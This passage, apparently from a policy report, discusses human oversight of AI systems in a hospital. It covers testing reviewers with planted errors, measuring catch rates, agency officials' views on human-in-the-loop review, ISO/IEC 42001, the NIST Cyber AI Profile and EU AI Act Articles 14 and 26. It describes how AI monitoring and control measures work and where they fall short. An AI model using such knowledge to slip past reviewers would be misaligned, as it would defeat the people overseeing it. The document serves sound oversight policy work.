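So the auditor would find nothing wrong about 60 per cent of the time. Planting errors would reveal the problem much faster, but none of these documents requires it.

One argument for flexibility is that a single threshold would not suit every action. A rule strict enough for IMG-02 would also require people to approve isolating the kitchen's menus, and the extra requests would add to the fatigue that NIST warns about. Regulators would also struggle to choose a catch rate, because it depends on which errors the testers plant.

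Government officials disagree about how much human involvement is practical. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports an October discussion in which Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection argued that a person must always be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep someone involved at every step, given cutbacks, and preferred restricted privileges with continuous monitoring. They agreed more on access, since Rojas would not give an agent his own privileges either. Both agencies could accept a rule on least privilege, but a fixed amount of human review would conflict with the position of one of them.

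These are good reasons not to set a universal threshold, but they don't justify leaving the catch rate unmeasured. A standard could require organisations to test their reviewers with planted errors, describe those errors and disclose the share caught, without setting a pass mark. Customers and regulators could then see, for example, that one hospital's reviewers caught 60 per cent of realistic errors while another hospital had never tested its reviewers.

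The hospital can get much of this benefit now by setting its own target. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to set objectives for its AI, measurable where practicable, and to monitor and evaluate the results. The hospital could set a target for its reviewers to catch at least half of a set of planted errors based on the AI's past mistakes. If a test showed that they caught only 20 per cent and the hospital did nothing, an auditor would have grounds to record a failure. However, an organisation with careless reviewers is the least likely to volunteer for such a test.

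The law firm Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026) notes that the Cyber AI Profile is non-binding but could become a benchmark that regulators and plaintiffs use to judge whether a company took reasonable care. A hospital that completed the paperwork but never tested its reviewers might then have to justify that omission in court.

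### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely. The design must help them stay aware of automation bias.

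Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

The hospital's network monitor is probably not high-risk. The Act's list covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure and of utilities such as water and electricity, but its preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity. An AI that watched for staff opening patients' records without a reason and recommended suspending a nurse would probably be high-risk, because the list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. The Act doesn't exempt a listed system that profiles people, even if it only gives advice.

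For that system, the developer would have to build in the means of oversight or specify measures for the hospital to put in place. Under Article 26, the hospital would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, whereas nobody can fine a company simply for missing an outcome in NIST's framework.

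Article 14 is more specific than NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 about what the overseer must be able to do, but none of the three sets a required rate for catching errors. Article 14's provision on automation bias may achieve little on its own, since training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from flawed advice.

The Act sets a stricter rule for AI systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have each verified it separately, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. This resembles the hospital's rule for erasing a server.

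A hospital buying the staff-monitoring system before December 2027 could still write these requirements into the contract. It could ask the supplier to show each recommendation with the access logs behind it, let the manager reject it as easily as approve it, and support planted tests.
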